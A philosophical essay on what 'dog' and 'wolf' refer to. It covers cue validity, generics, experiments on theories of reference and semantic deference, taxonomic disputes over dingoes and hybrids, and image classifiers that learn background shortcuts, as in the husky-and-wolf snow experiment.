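How useful a feature is as a sign of a category depends on two proportions that are easy to confuse. Prevalence is the proportion of the category's members that have the feature, such as the proportion of dogs that wear collars. Cue validity is the proportion of things with the feature that belong to the category, such as the proportion of collar-wearing animals that are dogs.

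Suppose a district contains 1,000 dogs, 980 cats and 20 wolves, ignoring other animals. 600 of the dogs and 130 of the cats wear collars, and biologists have fitted all 20 wolves with radio collars. The prevalence of collars among dogs is 60%, because 600 of the 1,000 dogs wear one. The cue validity of a collar is 80%, because 600 of the 750 animals with collars are dogs. The table adds figures for two other signs, which are also invented.

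| Sign | Dogs that have it | Cats that have it | Wolves that have it | Prevalence among dogs | Cue validity for dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wears a collar | 600 | 130 | 20 | 60% | 80% |
| Has four legs | 990 | 980 | 20 | 99% | 50% |
| Looks like a dog | 950 | 0 | 18 | 95% | 98% |

Nearly all dogs have four legs, but so do cats, so counting legs doesn't help much in identifying a dog. In this district, looking like a dog is an excellent sign that an animal is one, but it gives the wrong answer for 18 of the 20 wolves. Its cue validity is high only because wolves are rare. If the district had 1,000 wolves and 900 of them looked like dogs, then even with no change in the dogs' appearance, the cue validity would drop to about 51%.

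We cannot use these figures to settle the extension of "dog", because we had to assume an extension to calculate them. If the word covered wolves as well, all 968 doglike animals would be dogs, and the cue validity of looking like a dog would be 100%. Likewise, a psychologist who measures how well people's heuristics work must first decide what counts as a mistake.

### Pet fish

A goldfish is an excellent example of a pet fish, but a rather poor example of a pet, since it isn't furry or affectionate, and of a fish, since it doesn't live in the sea and people don't eat it. Philosophers who reject prototypes as meanings, including Johnston and Leslie, have emphasised this case. People can understand phrases they have never heard before, so the meaning of a phrase should depend on the meanings of its words. But it is hard to see how the typical pet and the typical fish could combine to give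 the typical pet fish. If the meanings of words instead determine which things the words apply to, combining them is simple, because "pet fish" applies to whatever is both a pet and a fish.

Hampton suggests that when people combine two categories, they pool the features of the two prototypes and drop those that conflict. Some things may fit the resulting prototype better than they fit either of the originals. As evidence, he found that 54% of participants in one group agreed that a lift is a vehicle, while 82% in another group agreed that it is a machine that is also a vehicle. Half of the participants said that a mushroom is either a fruit or a vegetable, although only 10% called it a vegetable and nobody called it a fruit.

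Nothing can be a machine that is also a vehicle without being a vehicle. If both groups used "vehicle" in the same sense, at least some people answered wrongly, and how they combine prototypes may explain why. Johnston and Leslie can accept Hampton's account of how psi-concepts combine while denying that it is an account of what the phrases apply to. A defender of prototypes could reply that the longer phrase leads people to take "vehicle" more loosely. This is plausible for a vague word, but it is a serious drawback if meanings must shift whenever people give inconsistent answers.

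### "Dogs have four legs"

Johnston and Leslie hypothesise that the heuristics in a person's psi-concept of a dog are largely generics, which are general statements without words such as "all" or "most", like "dogs have four legs" or "dogs bark". A dog that has lost a leg does not make "dogs have four legs" false. *Generics and the Structure of the Mind* (Leslie 2007) gives similar examples, including "tigers are striped", which can be true even if some tigers have no stripes.

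Generics do not simply mean that a property is common, either. People accept "mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus" although only a small minority of mosquitoes do, and many reject "books are paperbacks" even where most books are. Leslie thinks generics express a basic way of generalising that the mind uses by default. The philosopher Almotahari argues that this view is compatible with the claim that the meaning of generics depends on context in a distinctive way.

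The hypothesis would explain why people cannot turn what they know about dogs into a definition. A list of generics describes what dogs are like without specifying what an animal must have to be one. Someone can accept every generic on the list without deciding whether a silent, three-legged animal is a dog. *Generics and Concepts* gives the hypothesis some independent support by pointing out that the sentences researchers use to describe people's concepts closely resemble generics.

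However, Hampton explains the same facts without giving generics a special role. If people represent dogs by a cluster of features that tend to go together, and do not worry about exact boundaries, they will accept statements that have exceptions. Both accounts predict that people will say "dogs have four legs" and make an exception for an injured dog, so this observation does not favour either one.

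Knowing a generic also differs from being able to recognise an animal. From "Dogs have four legs" we can infer that a dog probably has four legs, but the walker has to infer from an animal's features that it is a dog. In the invented figures, 99% of dogs have four legs, but she would be wrong about half of the four-legged animals if she took them all to be dogs. Johnston and Leslie therefore need to say which generics people use for recognition and how they combine them. The argument about Ms. S and Mr. G doesn't depend on the answer, since it requires only that the two share their heuristics.

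### Appearance or inner nature?

Other researchers have tested theories of reference more directly, by asking people whether a word still applies to a thing that looks like one kind but has the inner nature of another. The description theory predicts that people will judge by the features they associate with the word, while the causal-historical theory, based on Kripke and Putnam, predicts that they will judge by the nature of the things earlier speakers applied it to.

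*Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms* (Devitt and Porter, 2021) reviews several experiments in which neither prediction did well. In 1996, Nick Braisby, Bradley Franks and James Hampton used stories like Putnam's about robot cats. Only 58% of the answers in one experiment and 76% in another agreed with the causal-historical theory. Many participants also seemed to contradict themselves by giving the same verdict on two statements, that Tibby is a cat but not a mammal and that Tibby is not a cat but a robot.

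Such results have led some researchers to an ambiguity theory, which holds that a word such as "water" has two meanings, one that depends on familiar properties and one that depends on inner nature. People who seem to contradict each other may therefore be using different meanings. Kevin Tobia, George Newman and Joshua Knobe found some support for this theory by telling people a story about a fish that scientists had produced by altering the genes of salmon. People were more willing to call the fish a salmon in a legal context than in a scientific one.

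A hybrid theory gives the word a single meaning with a descriptive part (familiar properties) and a historical part (causal history). In ordinary cases, both parts pick out the same things. When they pick out different things, there may be no fact of the matter about whether the word applies. If "dog" were a hybrid word, a wolf might fit the descriptive part but not the historical part. The walker's remark would then be neither definitely true nor definitely false, and it might be unsettled whether Ms. S's word covers wolves.

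One problem for the ambiguity theory is that speakers do not seem aware of any ambiguity. Jussi Jylkkä, Henry Railo and Jussi Haukioja let people answer "on the one hand yes, on the other hand no", but only 17% did. Devitt and Porter add that a word is ambiguous only if people regularly use it in each sense, as they do with "bank", and that it is not enough for a strange story to make them think of a second sense. By this standard, the walker would not have two words just because she might call a wolf a dog on one occasion and deny that it is one on another.

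### The catoblepas

Devitt and Porter expected better tests to support the causal-historical theory. They thought that asking people to judge a word's reference, or to say whether a prepared sentence was true, might influence the answers. So they began by asking people to write their own sentences.

Participants in one experiment read that medieval biologists had described animals called "catoblepas", which looked like bulls with very heavy heads, scaly backs and poisonous breath. No such animals ever existed, but historians had discovered that the biologists had seen wildebeest and described them badly. As in Kripke's story about Gödel, the description is false of what people originally encountered. Catoblepas were therefore wildebeest if the original encounter fixes the word's reference, but never existed if the description does.

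In the first test, 80 people wrote what they thought textbooks on the history of science should say about catoblepas. Devitt and Porter set aside 27 unclear or irrelevant answers. Of the rest, 30 treated catoblepas as real animals and 23 did not, which is not significantly different from an even split. Devitt and Porter then gave new participants a statement to judge, and later let others choose between two.

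| Task | Answers counted | Share treating catoblepas as real |
|---|---|---|
| Write what textbooks should say | 53 | 57% |
| Judge a statement that they were real but falsely described | 38 | 89% |
| Judge a statement that they did not really exist | 40 | 17.5% |
| Choose between the two, with the option of choosing both | 40 | 60% |

People mostly agreed with whichever statement they saw. Devitt and Porter think a general tendency to agree is too weak to explain such a large difference. In a further test, 62 people judged both statements in turn, and half of them contradicted themselves. Their explanations gave little sign that they had two meanings in mind. One wrote that the animals were real but that the medieval name did not belong to them. The people who chose between the statements rated their confidence at about 8 out of 10 on average, which is surprising if they were choosing between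 two equally good meanings.

Devitt and Porter conclude that the test was partly at fault, because their participants had never seen the word "catoblepas". It had no established meaning in their language, so they had to guess what the experimenters meant by it. Devitt and Porter still think people would guess a kind of meaning they knew from other words, so the answers are indirect evidence that some words for animals and plants depend on descriptions and others on causal history. That inference is reasonable, but the evidence is much weaker than what a direct test of a familiar word such as "dog" would give.

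They argue that different words work in different ways, rather than proposing a single new theory to replace the rivals. They prefer the hybrid theory to the ambiguity theory in most cases where both are possible. Biologists use "echidna" for animals with a certain deep nature or history, whereas "predator" describes what an animal does. Ordinary speakers may use "salmon" as a hybrid word, because they care about the fish's practical qualities as well as its nature. "Dog" is probably more like "salmon" than "echidna", since dogs mattered to people long before there were biologists, but we cannot learn this from the catoblepas experiments.

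In *Reports from Twin Earth* (2019), Haukioja and two colleagues tested five familiar words, including "tiger". In some stories, a new sample looked like the familiar kind but had a different inner structure, and in others it had the same structure but looked different. People treated both appearance and inner structure as important, and their judgements varied by degrees with how similar the new sample was to the familiar kind.

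Devitt and Porter question the stories in which only appearance differs. One involved a greenish solid made of H₂O that did not melt below about 800°C. If its inner nature were the same as water's, it should behave like water, so people who refused to call it water may have been judging by its inner nature. Devitt and Porter suggest using living things, whose surroundings can change their appearance without changing their kind. An experimenter might describe a dog whose diet as a puppy had left it hairless and oddly shaped, and ask whether it was still a dog.

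*Are Natural Kind Terms Ambiguous?* reports a larger online experiment that also counts against the ambiguity theory. In it, 600 people read stories about samples that looked exactly like a familiar kind but differed in deep structure. Researchers tried three sets of questions, and the answers did not match the theory's predictions. There is fairly good evidence, then, that deep structure matters to ordinary speakers when they use familiar words, but less agreement about how much appearance matters too.

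In these experiments, people read all the relevant facts in the story, so they don't have to rely on anyone else for them. This makes the stories useful for finding out whether people care about inner nature, but none of the experiments is mainly about deference. Ms. S and Mr. G could both care about inner nature and still differ in whether they let zoologists correct their use of "dog".

### Asking an expert

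The psychologist Barbara Malt came closer to testing deference by asking people about objects that seemed to fall between two categories. They could answer that they would ask an expert, that people could call the object whichever they wanted, or that they could tell which it was with more time. For natural kinds, 75% chose to ask an expert. For artefacts, such as something between a boat and a ship, 63% said people could call it whichever they wanted.

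Malt's question shows whom people would consult, but not whether they would accept the answer. In *Deference in Categorisation*, Braisby (2001) therefore tested whether people changed their minds about borderline biological examples when told how others classified them. About half switched to agree with experts, but about a quarter also switched to agree with non-experts. Later experiments with chemical substances also found limited deference to experts and some deference to non-experts.

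The comparison with non-experts is useful because people may switch for reasons unrelated to expertise. Some may want to be agreeable. Others may never have had a settled opinion, since people often give a different answer about a borderline case when asked again later. If as many people would switch for these reasons in both conditions, only about a quarter of the participants switched because the opinion came from an expert.

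Braisby first tested whether classification follows inner nature, and found that even large changes in genetic structure did not always lead people to reclassify a thing. In *Similarity and Categorisation*, he also found that judgements of similarity don't always match judgements of category, and that the results depend on the perspective people are asked to take. So someone may follow a zoologist when thinking about biology but ignore him when choosing a pet. Hampton thinks that everyday speakers often use even biological words loosely, without deferring to their technical meanings. Deference to experts is therefore probably less common, and less uniform, than Putnam's examples suggest.

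### Deference or trust?

Even the quarter of Braisby's participants who seem to have responded to expertise may have deferred epistemically rather than semantically. If a zoologist says that a strange animal is a dog, people may suppose that she has noticed something about its teeth or knows something about its parents. The comparison with non-experts cannot rule this out, because people have good reason to think that a zoologist knows more about animals than a passer-by.

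People might defer to zoologists only because they trust them to know more about the animal. To rule this out, an experimenter would have to tell participants everything a zoologist could reveal about it. Participants could first learn its ancestry, genes, appearance and behaviour, and say whether it was a dog. Some groups would then be told that zoologists called it a dog and others that they did not, with every other fact the same. If people's answers still followed the zoologists', and did so more than they followed non-experts', trust in better information about the animal would be a much less likely explanation.

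De Brabanter and Leclercq have designed a survey that makes some of these distinctions. They proposed it in *Proposition d'une enquête empirique sur les intuitions « externalistes » des locuteurs* (2019; "Proposal for an empirical survey of speakers' externalist intuitions"). *Using semantic deference to test an extension of indexical externalism beyond natural-kind terms* describes the procedure. Participants judge statements such as "An emu is a bird" and then receive a reason to revise their judgements. The reason may concern how the community uses the word, what current experts say, or what future scientists discover about the nature of birds. The survey also includes words such as "summer" and "contract" to test whether people treat them like "bird".

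The condition about future discoveries is the least suitable for detecting deference to people. Participants learn that science has come closer to the true nature of birds and that emus do not share it. Those who then deny that emus are birds seem to let the nature of birds determine what "bird" applies to, and they may be relying on scientists only for facts about that nature.

The condition about community usage is more informative, because participants learn nothing new about emus from it. Someone who revises her statement after learning how other people use "bird" is at least trying to speak as they do. The condition about current experts lies in between, since participants may suppose that the experts have examined emus more carefully. De Brabanter and Leclercq also note that people can follow a dictionary or a parent without treating either as the source of a word's meaning, if they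 expect it or the parent to follow the right source.

The survey was still in progress when De Brabanter and Leclercq described it in 2020. In the summary of a talk, Leclercq and De Brabanter (2023) say their investigations show that people treat some words from the social sciences and ordinary language as depending on the nature of what they refer to. They give no figures there, so others cannot yet assess the evidence for this conclusion.

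It would also help to separate the kinds of deference if experimenters asked people who accept a correction whether what they said before was false. In 2006, the International Astronomical Union voted for a definition of "planet" that excluded Pluto. One person might say that Pluto used to be a planet and astronomers changed the rules, while another might say that Pluto was never a planet and everyone had been wrong. Both accept the correction, but only the second thinks it shows that her earlier statements were false. Johnston and Leslie's argument requires that Mr. G's earlier remarks were mistakes, so he has to respond about wolves as the second person does about Pluto.

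## When biologists disagree about dogs and wolves

In their 2012 paper, Johnston and Leslie treat dogs as a subspecies of the grey wolf, *Canis lupus familiaris*. In the later chapter, dogs are a separate species, *Canis familiaris*. (The first word of such a name gives the genus, the second the species, and any third the subspecies.) Zoologists use both names, so neither version is simply a mistake. But Mr. G lets experts settle what "dog" applies to, so if they disagree about what dogs are, it is less clear what his word means.

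### Two names for the dog

The Swedish naturalist Carl Linnaeus named the dog *Canis familiaris* and the wolf *Canis lupus* in 1758. The 2005 edition of *Mammal Species of the World*, a standard checklist, treats them as one species. Its wolf entry, reproduced in the online archive Plazi as *Canis lupus Linnaeus 1758*, lists 37 subspecies, including the domestic dog. The entry describes dogs as "artificial variants created by domestication and selective breeding" and cites genetic studies in support, but notes that including them "may stretch the subspecies concept". Subspecies usually occupy particular regions, whereas dogs live wherever people do.

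The Global Biodiversity Information Facility uses the same classification in its entry *Canis lupus familiaris Linnaeus, 1758*. National Geographic notes in its style manual that scientists disagree about this, and that the Integrated Taxonomic Information System, a collaboration of North American government agencies and other organisations, also prefers to treat the dog as a subspecies of wolf.

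The American Society of Mammalogists' *Mammal Diversity Database* (2026), by contrast, lists the dog as a separate species, *Canis familiaris*. Mammalogists maintain this list and revise it often, and the July 2026 version has 6,904 species, 17 of them domestic. Yet its note on the dog reads "domestic form of *Canis lupus*", so both checklists treat dogs as descendants of wolves and differ only on whether a domesticated descendant still belongs to its ancestor's species.

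The International Commission on Zoological Nomenclature rules on disputes about animals' scientific names. In *Opinion 2027* (2003), it considered 17 wild species, including the wolf, whose names were no older than those of their domestic forms. Older names normally have priority, so zoologists who treated a wild species and its domestic descendants as one species might have had to use the domestic name for both. By 19 votes to 5, the Commission ruled that *lupus* and the other wild names remain valid. It added that these names include the domestic animals "if these are not distinguishable", but it did not say whether dogs are distinguishable from wolves.

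The Commission's rules deliberately leave taxonomists to decide whether dogs and wolves belong to one species, so zoologists on both sides can accept the ruling. The 2005 checklist cites it, and the Mammal Diversity Database cites a later article by the three zoologists who had asked for the ruling. If Mr. G deferred to the Commission, he would learn what to call the species that contains wolves, but not whether it also contains his neighbour's terrier.

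### Are dogs wolves?

A poodle is *familiaris* on both lists, and a wild wolf in Norway is *lupus* but not *familiaris* on either. Dingoes aside, zoologists will therefore give the same answer about which animals are dogs whichever list they use. The dispute affects the word "wolf" more.

The 2005 checklist gives "Wolf" as the common name of *Canis lupus*, and it includes dogs in that species. Taken literally, this implies that every poodle is a wolf. But a zoologist can accept the classification and still keep the word "wolf" for the wild animals. Similarly, zoologists classify people as animals, but a "No animals" sign on a restaurant door does not exclude the customers. The table shows what depends on which way "wolf" is used.

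| Sentence | If "wolf" covers all of *Canis lupus*, including dogs | If "wolf" covers only the wild animals |
|---|---|---|
| "That poodle is a dog" | True | True |
| "That poodle is a wolf" | True | False |
| "Some wolves are dogs" | True | False |
| "That wild wolf in Norway is a dog" | False | False |

Johnston and Leslie's argument relies on the premise that the experts count no wolf as a dog. If "wolf" covers all of *Canis lupus*, the premise is false, because poodles are then both wolves and dogs. The premise should be that the experts count no wild grey wolf as a dog, which is true whether or not dogs are classified as *Canis lupus* and is enough for the argument.

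The choice of classification matters more if Mr. G means by "dog" any animal of his neighbour's terrier's species, whichever zoologists say that is. His word would then exclude wild wolves on the Mammal Diversity Database's list but include them on the 2005 list, which puts terriers and wolves in the same species, *Canis lupus*. So knowing that he defers to zoologists doesn't settle whether his word covers wolves. It excludes them on both lists only if he defers to zoologists about which animals are dogs, rather than about which animals belong to the terrier's species.

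The 2005 classification also makes the wide extension of "dog" less arbitrary. If Ms. S's word covers dogs and grey wolves, it covers most of what some zoologists consider a single species. Without having consulted zoologists, she would be using "dog" for the species, while they use it for one subspecies.

### Putnam's two biologists

Biologists can know all the same facts about an animal and still disagree about whether it is a dog. In *Causal theories of reference*, the philosopher Henry Jackman describes Putnam's example of an animal that is genetically and molecularly indistinguishable from a dog but has a completely separate evolutionary history. A molecular biologist would count it as a dog because of what it is made of, but an evolutionary biologist would not, because it does not share dogs' ancestry.

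No further test could settle this disagreement, because it is about which facts are essential to being a dog. Jackman relates it to Putnam's view that what is important about a kind depends on people's interests. If Mr. G took this animal to both biologists, one would tell him it was a dog and the other would tell him it wasn't. Both would be experts, and neither would be mistaken about the animal.

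No such animal exists, but the actual history of dogs raises a similar problem. Cairns, Letnic and colleagues (2025) review the genetic evidence in *Taxonomic tangles posed by human association* and date the start of dogs' evolution to between 20,000 and 40,000 years ago. Dogs may share a common ancestor with the wolves alive today, or they may come from several separate populations of grey wolves, but on current evidence they did not simply descend from today's wolves. Geneticists distinguish at least three early lineages of dogs (eastern, Arctic and western) and are unsure whether these had one origin or several.

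An evolutionary biologist might want to define dogs as a certain ancestor and all its descendants. If the three lineages came from one early population of dogs, this definition could work. But if they came from different populations of wolves, the last common ancestor of all dogs was a wolf, and some of its other descendants may be wild wolves today. The definition would then have to include those wolves or leave out some dogs. In that case, something other than descent would distinguish dogs from wolves, perhaps a history of living with people.

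Interbreeding is not a simple test either. Under a strict version of the biological species concept, animals that can breed with one another belong to the same species. Dogs, wolves and coyotes can all interbreed, and Cairns and colleagues consider the strict version unsuitable for these animals because genes have passed between them so often. They look instead at whether behaviour and geography keep two populations mostly apart.

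### Dingoes

Dingoes have lived in Australia for more than 3,000 years, judging by the oldest directly dated bones. They look like dogs, live mostly without people and breed only at certain times of year. The Mammal Diversity Database includes them in *Canis familiaris*, the domestic dog. The 2005 checklist provisionally classifies them as a separate subspecies of the grey wolf, *Canis lupus dingo*. Other zoologists treat them as a separate species, *Canis dingo*.

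Mr. G might turn to a specialist body, such as the Canid Specialist Group of the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), which compiles the Red List of threatened species. The group helped to organise a workshop whose 13 participants included the group's chair. *Old World Canis spp. with taxonomic ambiguity* (Alvares, Bogdanowicz and colleagues, 2019) reports the participants' view that dingoes are feral domestic dogs and so should not be assessed for the Red List. But the group's *Dingo Working Group* page now describes dingoes as a "wild canid closely related to domestic dogs", which presumably means that they are not domestic dogs. So even a single group of experts may give Mr. G different answers depending on where he looks.

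The dispute is partly about evidence. In 2020, Stephen Jackson and colleagues, who regard dingoes as *Canis familiaris*, listed what could change their minds, including evidence that dingoes bred in effective isolation from other canids and differed more from domestic breeds than the breeds did from one another. Cairns and colleagues think recent work meets the conditions. Genetic studies suggest that dingoes have been separate from other dogs for 8,000 to 11,000 years and that few interbreed with domestic dogs today. Dingoes also lack the extra copies of a starch-digestion gene that many domestic dogs acquired as farming spread. On one measure of genetic difference, dingoes are about as far from the village dogs of Asia as wolves are.

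This is good evidence that dingoes are a distinct population, but it doesn't determine how zoologists should classify them. Jackson and colleagues also argue that people probably brought the dingoes' ancestors to Australia and that these ancestors were already domesticated. Cairns and colleagues reply that people also carried rusa deer and Malay civets between islands, and nobody considers those animals domesticated. What counts as domestication depends partly on how the word is defined. Cairns also helps to run the Dingo Working Group and advises a dingo foundation. These roles may influence how much she and her colleagues want dingoes to have their own name, but they are no reason to reject the genetic evidence.

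The name used for dingoes has practical consequences. In May 2024, a scientific committee in New South Wales decided that dingoes could not be listed as threatened under state law because an official directory of Australian animals used the name *Canis familiaris* for them. If dingoes share a name with pet dogs, the law cannot easily protect dingoes without also protecting pets.

Dingoes could still be dogs even if everyone agreed on the name *Canis dingo*. African and Asian elephants belong to different species, but both are elephants. Cairns and colleagues themselves describe dingoes as descended from an early lineage of dogs, and write of "dogs, including both dingoes and domestic dogs". They deny only that dingoes are *domestic* dogs. So to learn whether "dog" applies to dingoes, Mr. G has to ask zoologists how they use that word, as well as which scientific name they prefer. They may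 have no settled usage.

### Hybrids

The pup of a dog and a wolf is hard to classify for a different reason, which is that its ancestry is mixed. If dogs and wolves are one species, the pup clearly belongs to that species, but that does not settle whether it is a dog. If they are two species, the pup does not clearly belong to either.

The problem continues through later generations. Half the pup's ancestry is wolf. If it and its descendants mate only with dogs, the average share of wolf ancestry halves each time, to 25% in the second generation, 12.5% in the third and about 1.6% in the sixth. Almost everyone would call a distant descendant a dog, but these percentages don't provide a cutoff. If one zoologist required less than 5% wolf ancestry and another less than 1%, they would disagree about whether a typical animal in the fifth or sixth generation was a dog, even though their measurements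 of its ancestry matched.

Taxonomists sometimes handle animals of mixed ancestry by compromise. The 2005 entry describes the red wolf of North America as a hybrid of wolves and coyotes. Zoologists do not normally recognise hybrids as subspecies, as the entry notes, but it keeps the red wolf as one because its status is uncertain. This is sensible for a checklist, which has to put every animal somewhere. But it would be odd if the truth of a walker's remark that she had seen a wolf depended on such a compromise.

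### Tomatoes and fruit

Botanists and cooks disagree about whether tomatoes are fruits, though neither is ignorant about tomatoes and no study of tomatoes could resolve the disagreement. For a botanist, a fruit is the part of a plant that develops from the flower's ovary and contains the seeds, so tomatoes, cucumbers and pea pods are fruits. A cook thinks of fruit as something sweet that usually goes into desserts, and puts tomatoes with the vegetables.

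The philosopher Michael Devitt used the example to show how investigation can correct ordinary classification. He argued that we begin with clear examples of a kind, study what they have in common, and may then find that we had put some things in the wrong group. This is how we discover that whales are not fish and that tomatoes are fruits. Jackman accepts something like this method but doubts that a scientific classification has authority over everyday words just because it is scientific. He thinks science can correct our use of a word when we already take the word to name something with a hidden structure.

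This seems right about whales, because people who called them fish often expected them to breathe and reproduce like fish. A cook who leaves tomatoes out of a fruit salad doesn't expect them to lack seeds or to grow without flowers. She can learn all the botany and still not find that she was wrong to call anything in her kitchen a vegetable. In 1893, the United States Supreme Court considered a law that taxed imported vegetables but not fruit. The Court accepted that tomatoes were botanically fruit, but held that they were vegetables in the ordinary language of trade, so importers had to pay the tax.

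"Dog" is like "fish" in that most people assume dogs share more than an appearance, and would stop calling an animal a dog if it turned out to be a disguised squirrel. It is like "fruit" in that people also have their own reasons for distinguishing dogs from wolves, since they live with dogs, train them and keep them away from sheep. A shepherd may have little reason to care whether his collie and the wolf outside belong to the same species.

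### Which experts?

If zoologists disagree about whether dingoes are dogs, what Mr. G means could depend on his purposes. Putnam's view that importance depends on interests supports this answer, and Jackman uses it to explain how people can name kinds that science does not recognise. The philosopher John Dupré defends a broader view, which he calls promiscuous realism. He holds that there are many real ways of sorting living things, each suited to different purposes, and that scientific taxonomy is not automatically the correct one for ordinary speech. For example, Cairns and colleagues observe that many Indigenous languages have two words for dingoes, one for wild ones and another for those associated with people.

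However, if purposes fix extensions, real disagreements may be only apparent. A farmer who wants to protect his lambs says that dingoes are dogs, and a conservationist who wants to protect dingoes says that they are not. If each word followed its speaker's purpose, both would be right. In *On the Semantics of Artifactual and Social Kind Terms*, Olivero suggests treating such disputes as "metalinguistic negotiations", in which people who seem to be arguing about things are really arguing about how to use a word. The farmer and the conservationist would then disagree about what to call dingoes, which is worth arguing about when a law depends on it. This account fits the debate over the dingo's name fairly well, but not the question of whether dingoes often breed with pets, because the answer to that doesn't depend on what anyone calls them.

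Mr. G's meaning could also depend on which experts he would choose. A character in *Disagreement and Deference* (2003), a philosophical dialogue, might defer to chemists about water and to other authorities about sofas and pre-cooked deli meats. But many people have never chosen between, say, geneticists and breeders as authorities on dogs. If Mr. G would believe whichever zoologist he happened to reach, the extension of his word should not depend on which one that was. If he would choose the geneticist because he cares most about ancestry, his own view of what matters partly fixes the meaning, and this answer is close to the one about purposes.

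The meanings of everyday words may not depend on taxonomy at all. The anthropologist Scott Atran, who has studied how people in different cultures classify plants and animals, argues that scientific knowledge cannot simply replace folk knowledge in daily life. In his view, folk biology is not a set of rough theories of the kind scientists try to make more accurate. If so, zoologists who moved dogs from one species to another would not have corrected anyone's use of "dog". But Atran also says that folk and scientific classifications continue to interact, and the example of whales suggests that people sometimes let biologists correct them. The meaning of "dog" is more likely to be independent of the choice between *Canis familiaris* and *Canis lupus familiaris* than of everything zoologists might discover.

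Where none of this settles the matter, the reference of "dog" may be partly indeterminate, as Thuns suspects is true of many words. Some uses of the word can still be clear-cut, because we can count a sentence as true if it is true on every acceptable way of drawing the line, and false if it is false on all of them. On the classifications zoologists use, "That poodle is a dog" is then true, and "That wild wolf in Norway is a dog" is false. "That dingo is a dog" may be neither, and so may the same sentence about a wolf's great-grandchild. Mr. G can therefore be definitely mistaken about the wolves in the park even if there is no definite answer about whether dingoes are dogs.

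## What an image classifier's label "wolf" means

An image classifier is a program that takes in a picture and outputs a label from a fixed list, such as "wolf" or "husky". Like Ms. S, it goes by surface features. If it labels a husky "wolf", whether it has made a mistake depends on what the label means.

### From pixels to a label

A computer stores a photograph as numbers. A colour picture 224 pixels wide and 224 high has 50,176 pixels, each stored as three numbers, one each for red, green and blue, so the classifier starts from about 150,000 numbers. Most classifiers pass these through a neural network, made of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit combines numbers from the layer before, giving some more weight than others, and passes on the result. The last layer produces a score for each possible label, and the classifier gives the label with the highest score.

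The weights come from training. People supply pictures they have labelled, and the program compares its scores with their labels. It then changes the weights slightly to reduce its error on those pictures, and repeats this many times. Nobody has to define "wolf" for the program or specify which part of a picture to use.

A small example with invented numbers shows how a classifier can go wrong. Suppose it uses only two features, the length of the animal's muzzle and whether the bottom of the picture is light (1 if it is, 0 if not). Its score for "wolf" is 4 × light + 0 × muzzle − 2, and the formula 1/(1 + e<sup>−score</sup>) turns that score into a probability. A picture with a light bottom scores 2, so its probability of "wolf" is 88%. Any other picture scores −2, so its probability is 12%. If every wolf in the training pictures stands on snow and no husky does, these weights label every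 one of those pictures correctly. Ignoring the muzzle adds almost nothing to the classifier's training error, so further training would do little to change that.

*Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) describes shortcut learning as using a rule that predicts well in training but becomes unstable when conditions change. One such shortcut would be the rule that an animal with a collar is a dog, which works in a town but fails in a nature reserve full of collared wolves.

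### The husky and wolf experiment

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies using only 20 photographs, which they chose so that every wolf had snow in the background and no husky did. They took the features from an early layer of a network that Google had already trained, and fitted the weights by logistic regression, which uses the formula above. On 60 further photographs, the classifier labelled the animal "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

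The researchers built this bad classifier on purpose, to see whether people would notice what was wrong with it, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training produces one like it.

The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's labels. The classifier had labelled eight correctly, but had labelled a wolf without snow "husky" and a husky in snow "wolf". The researchers asked the students whether they trusted the algorithm to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then showed the same photographs with explanations marking the parts of each picture that had contributed to its label, and repeated the questions.

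Before seeing the explanations, 10 of the 27 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow or the background as something it might be using. Afterwards, only 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. All the students saw the explanations, so we can't tell how many would have thought of snow by looking at the photographs again. But the change is large, and a second look probably wouldn't account for all of it.

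The students' first answers also illustrate underdetermination. In eight of the ten photographs, the label "wolf" coincided with both wolves and snow, so they fitted either explanation. Only the other two could distinguish between the explanations, and most of the students missed their significance.

### How much backgrounds matter now

Image classifiers have improved a great deal since 2016. Current ones rely mainly on the object in the picture, but the background still affects them. Bersch, Tran and Roig tested 35 models in *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026), using photographs from ImageNet, a labelled collection with 1,000 categories. When they put objects on plain backgrounds, accuracy was about 12 to 16 percentage points lower than on the original photographs. When they removed the objects and filled in the gaps, six representative models still gave the missing object's label 13.3% of the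 time on average, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing.

Bersch and colleagues put objects on other backgrounds and measured how related each background was to the object. When they based this measure on how vision models represent the categories, accuracy fell steadily as the background became less related, by 9 to 19 points overall. Measures based on language gave different patterns.

Image classifiers also use surface cues other than backgrounds. In 2019, Geirhos and colleagues gave networks pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, and concluded that the networks relied on texture while people relied on shape. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, instead removed one kind of feature at a time. A standard network kept 80% of its original accuracy when they smoothed away texture. It kept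 only 28% when they destroyed the shapes of small parts by cutting the pictures into a six-by-six grid and shuffling the pieces, while human participants kept 76%. Two networks with more modern training kept 62% and 65%. So the older claim about texture seems to be wrong, although these networks still depend more than people do on the shapes of small parts.

In *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* (2025), researchers pasted a person into the corner of each of 60 pictures that a classifier had labelled "Siberian husky". The average score for "Siberian husky" fell from 0.377 to 0.265. A black patch instead of the person lowered it only to 0.342, so covering part of the picture does not explain most of the fall. *Vision Transformers for Zero-Shot Clustering of Animal Images* (2026) reports that when models grouped photographs of wolves without any labels, one group consisted of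 snowy scenes in all ten runs. These pictures came from 31 camera locations, so the models were not just recognising one snowy spot. However, this grouping does not show that a classifier would label snow "wolf".

How much a classifier relies on the background also depends on its design. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) tested a classifier made from a diffusion model, which is usually used to generate pictures. With the background removed, it got 81.3% right, compared with 97.1% for a more conventional model. Some of the cues that classifiers use may be invisible to people. *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026) examines the faint traces that JPEG compression leaves in photographs, which can become associated with particular labels.

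*Concept Regions Matter* (2025) warns that when a classifier's accuracy falls, an accuracy test may not show whether the classifier relied on backgrounds or mixed up similar categories. If it calls a husky in snow a wolf, the reason may be the snow or the husky's resemblance to a wolf. To find out, a researcher would have to change the background and keep the same husky.

### If the label means snow

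In the 2016 experiment, snow triggered the label "wolf". There are at least four answers to what the label meant, and they differ on whether the classifier's two apparent mistakes were really mistakes.

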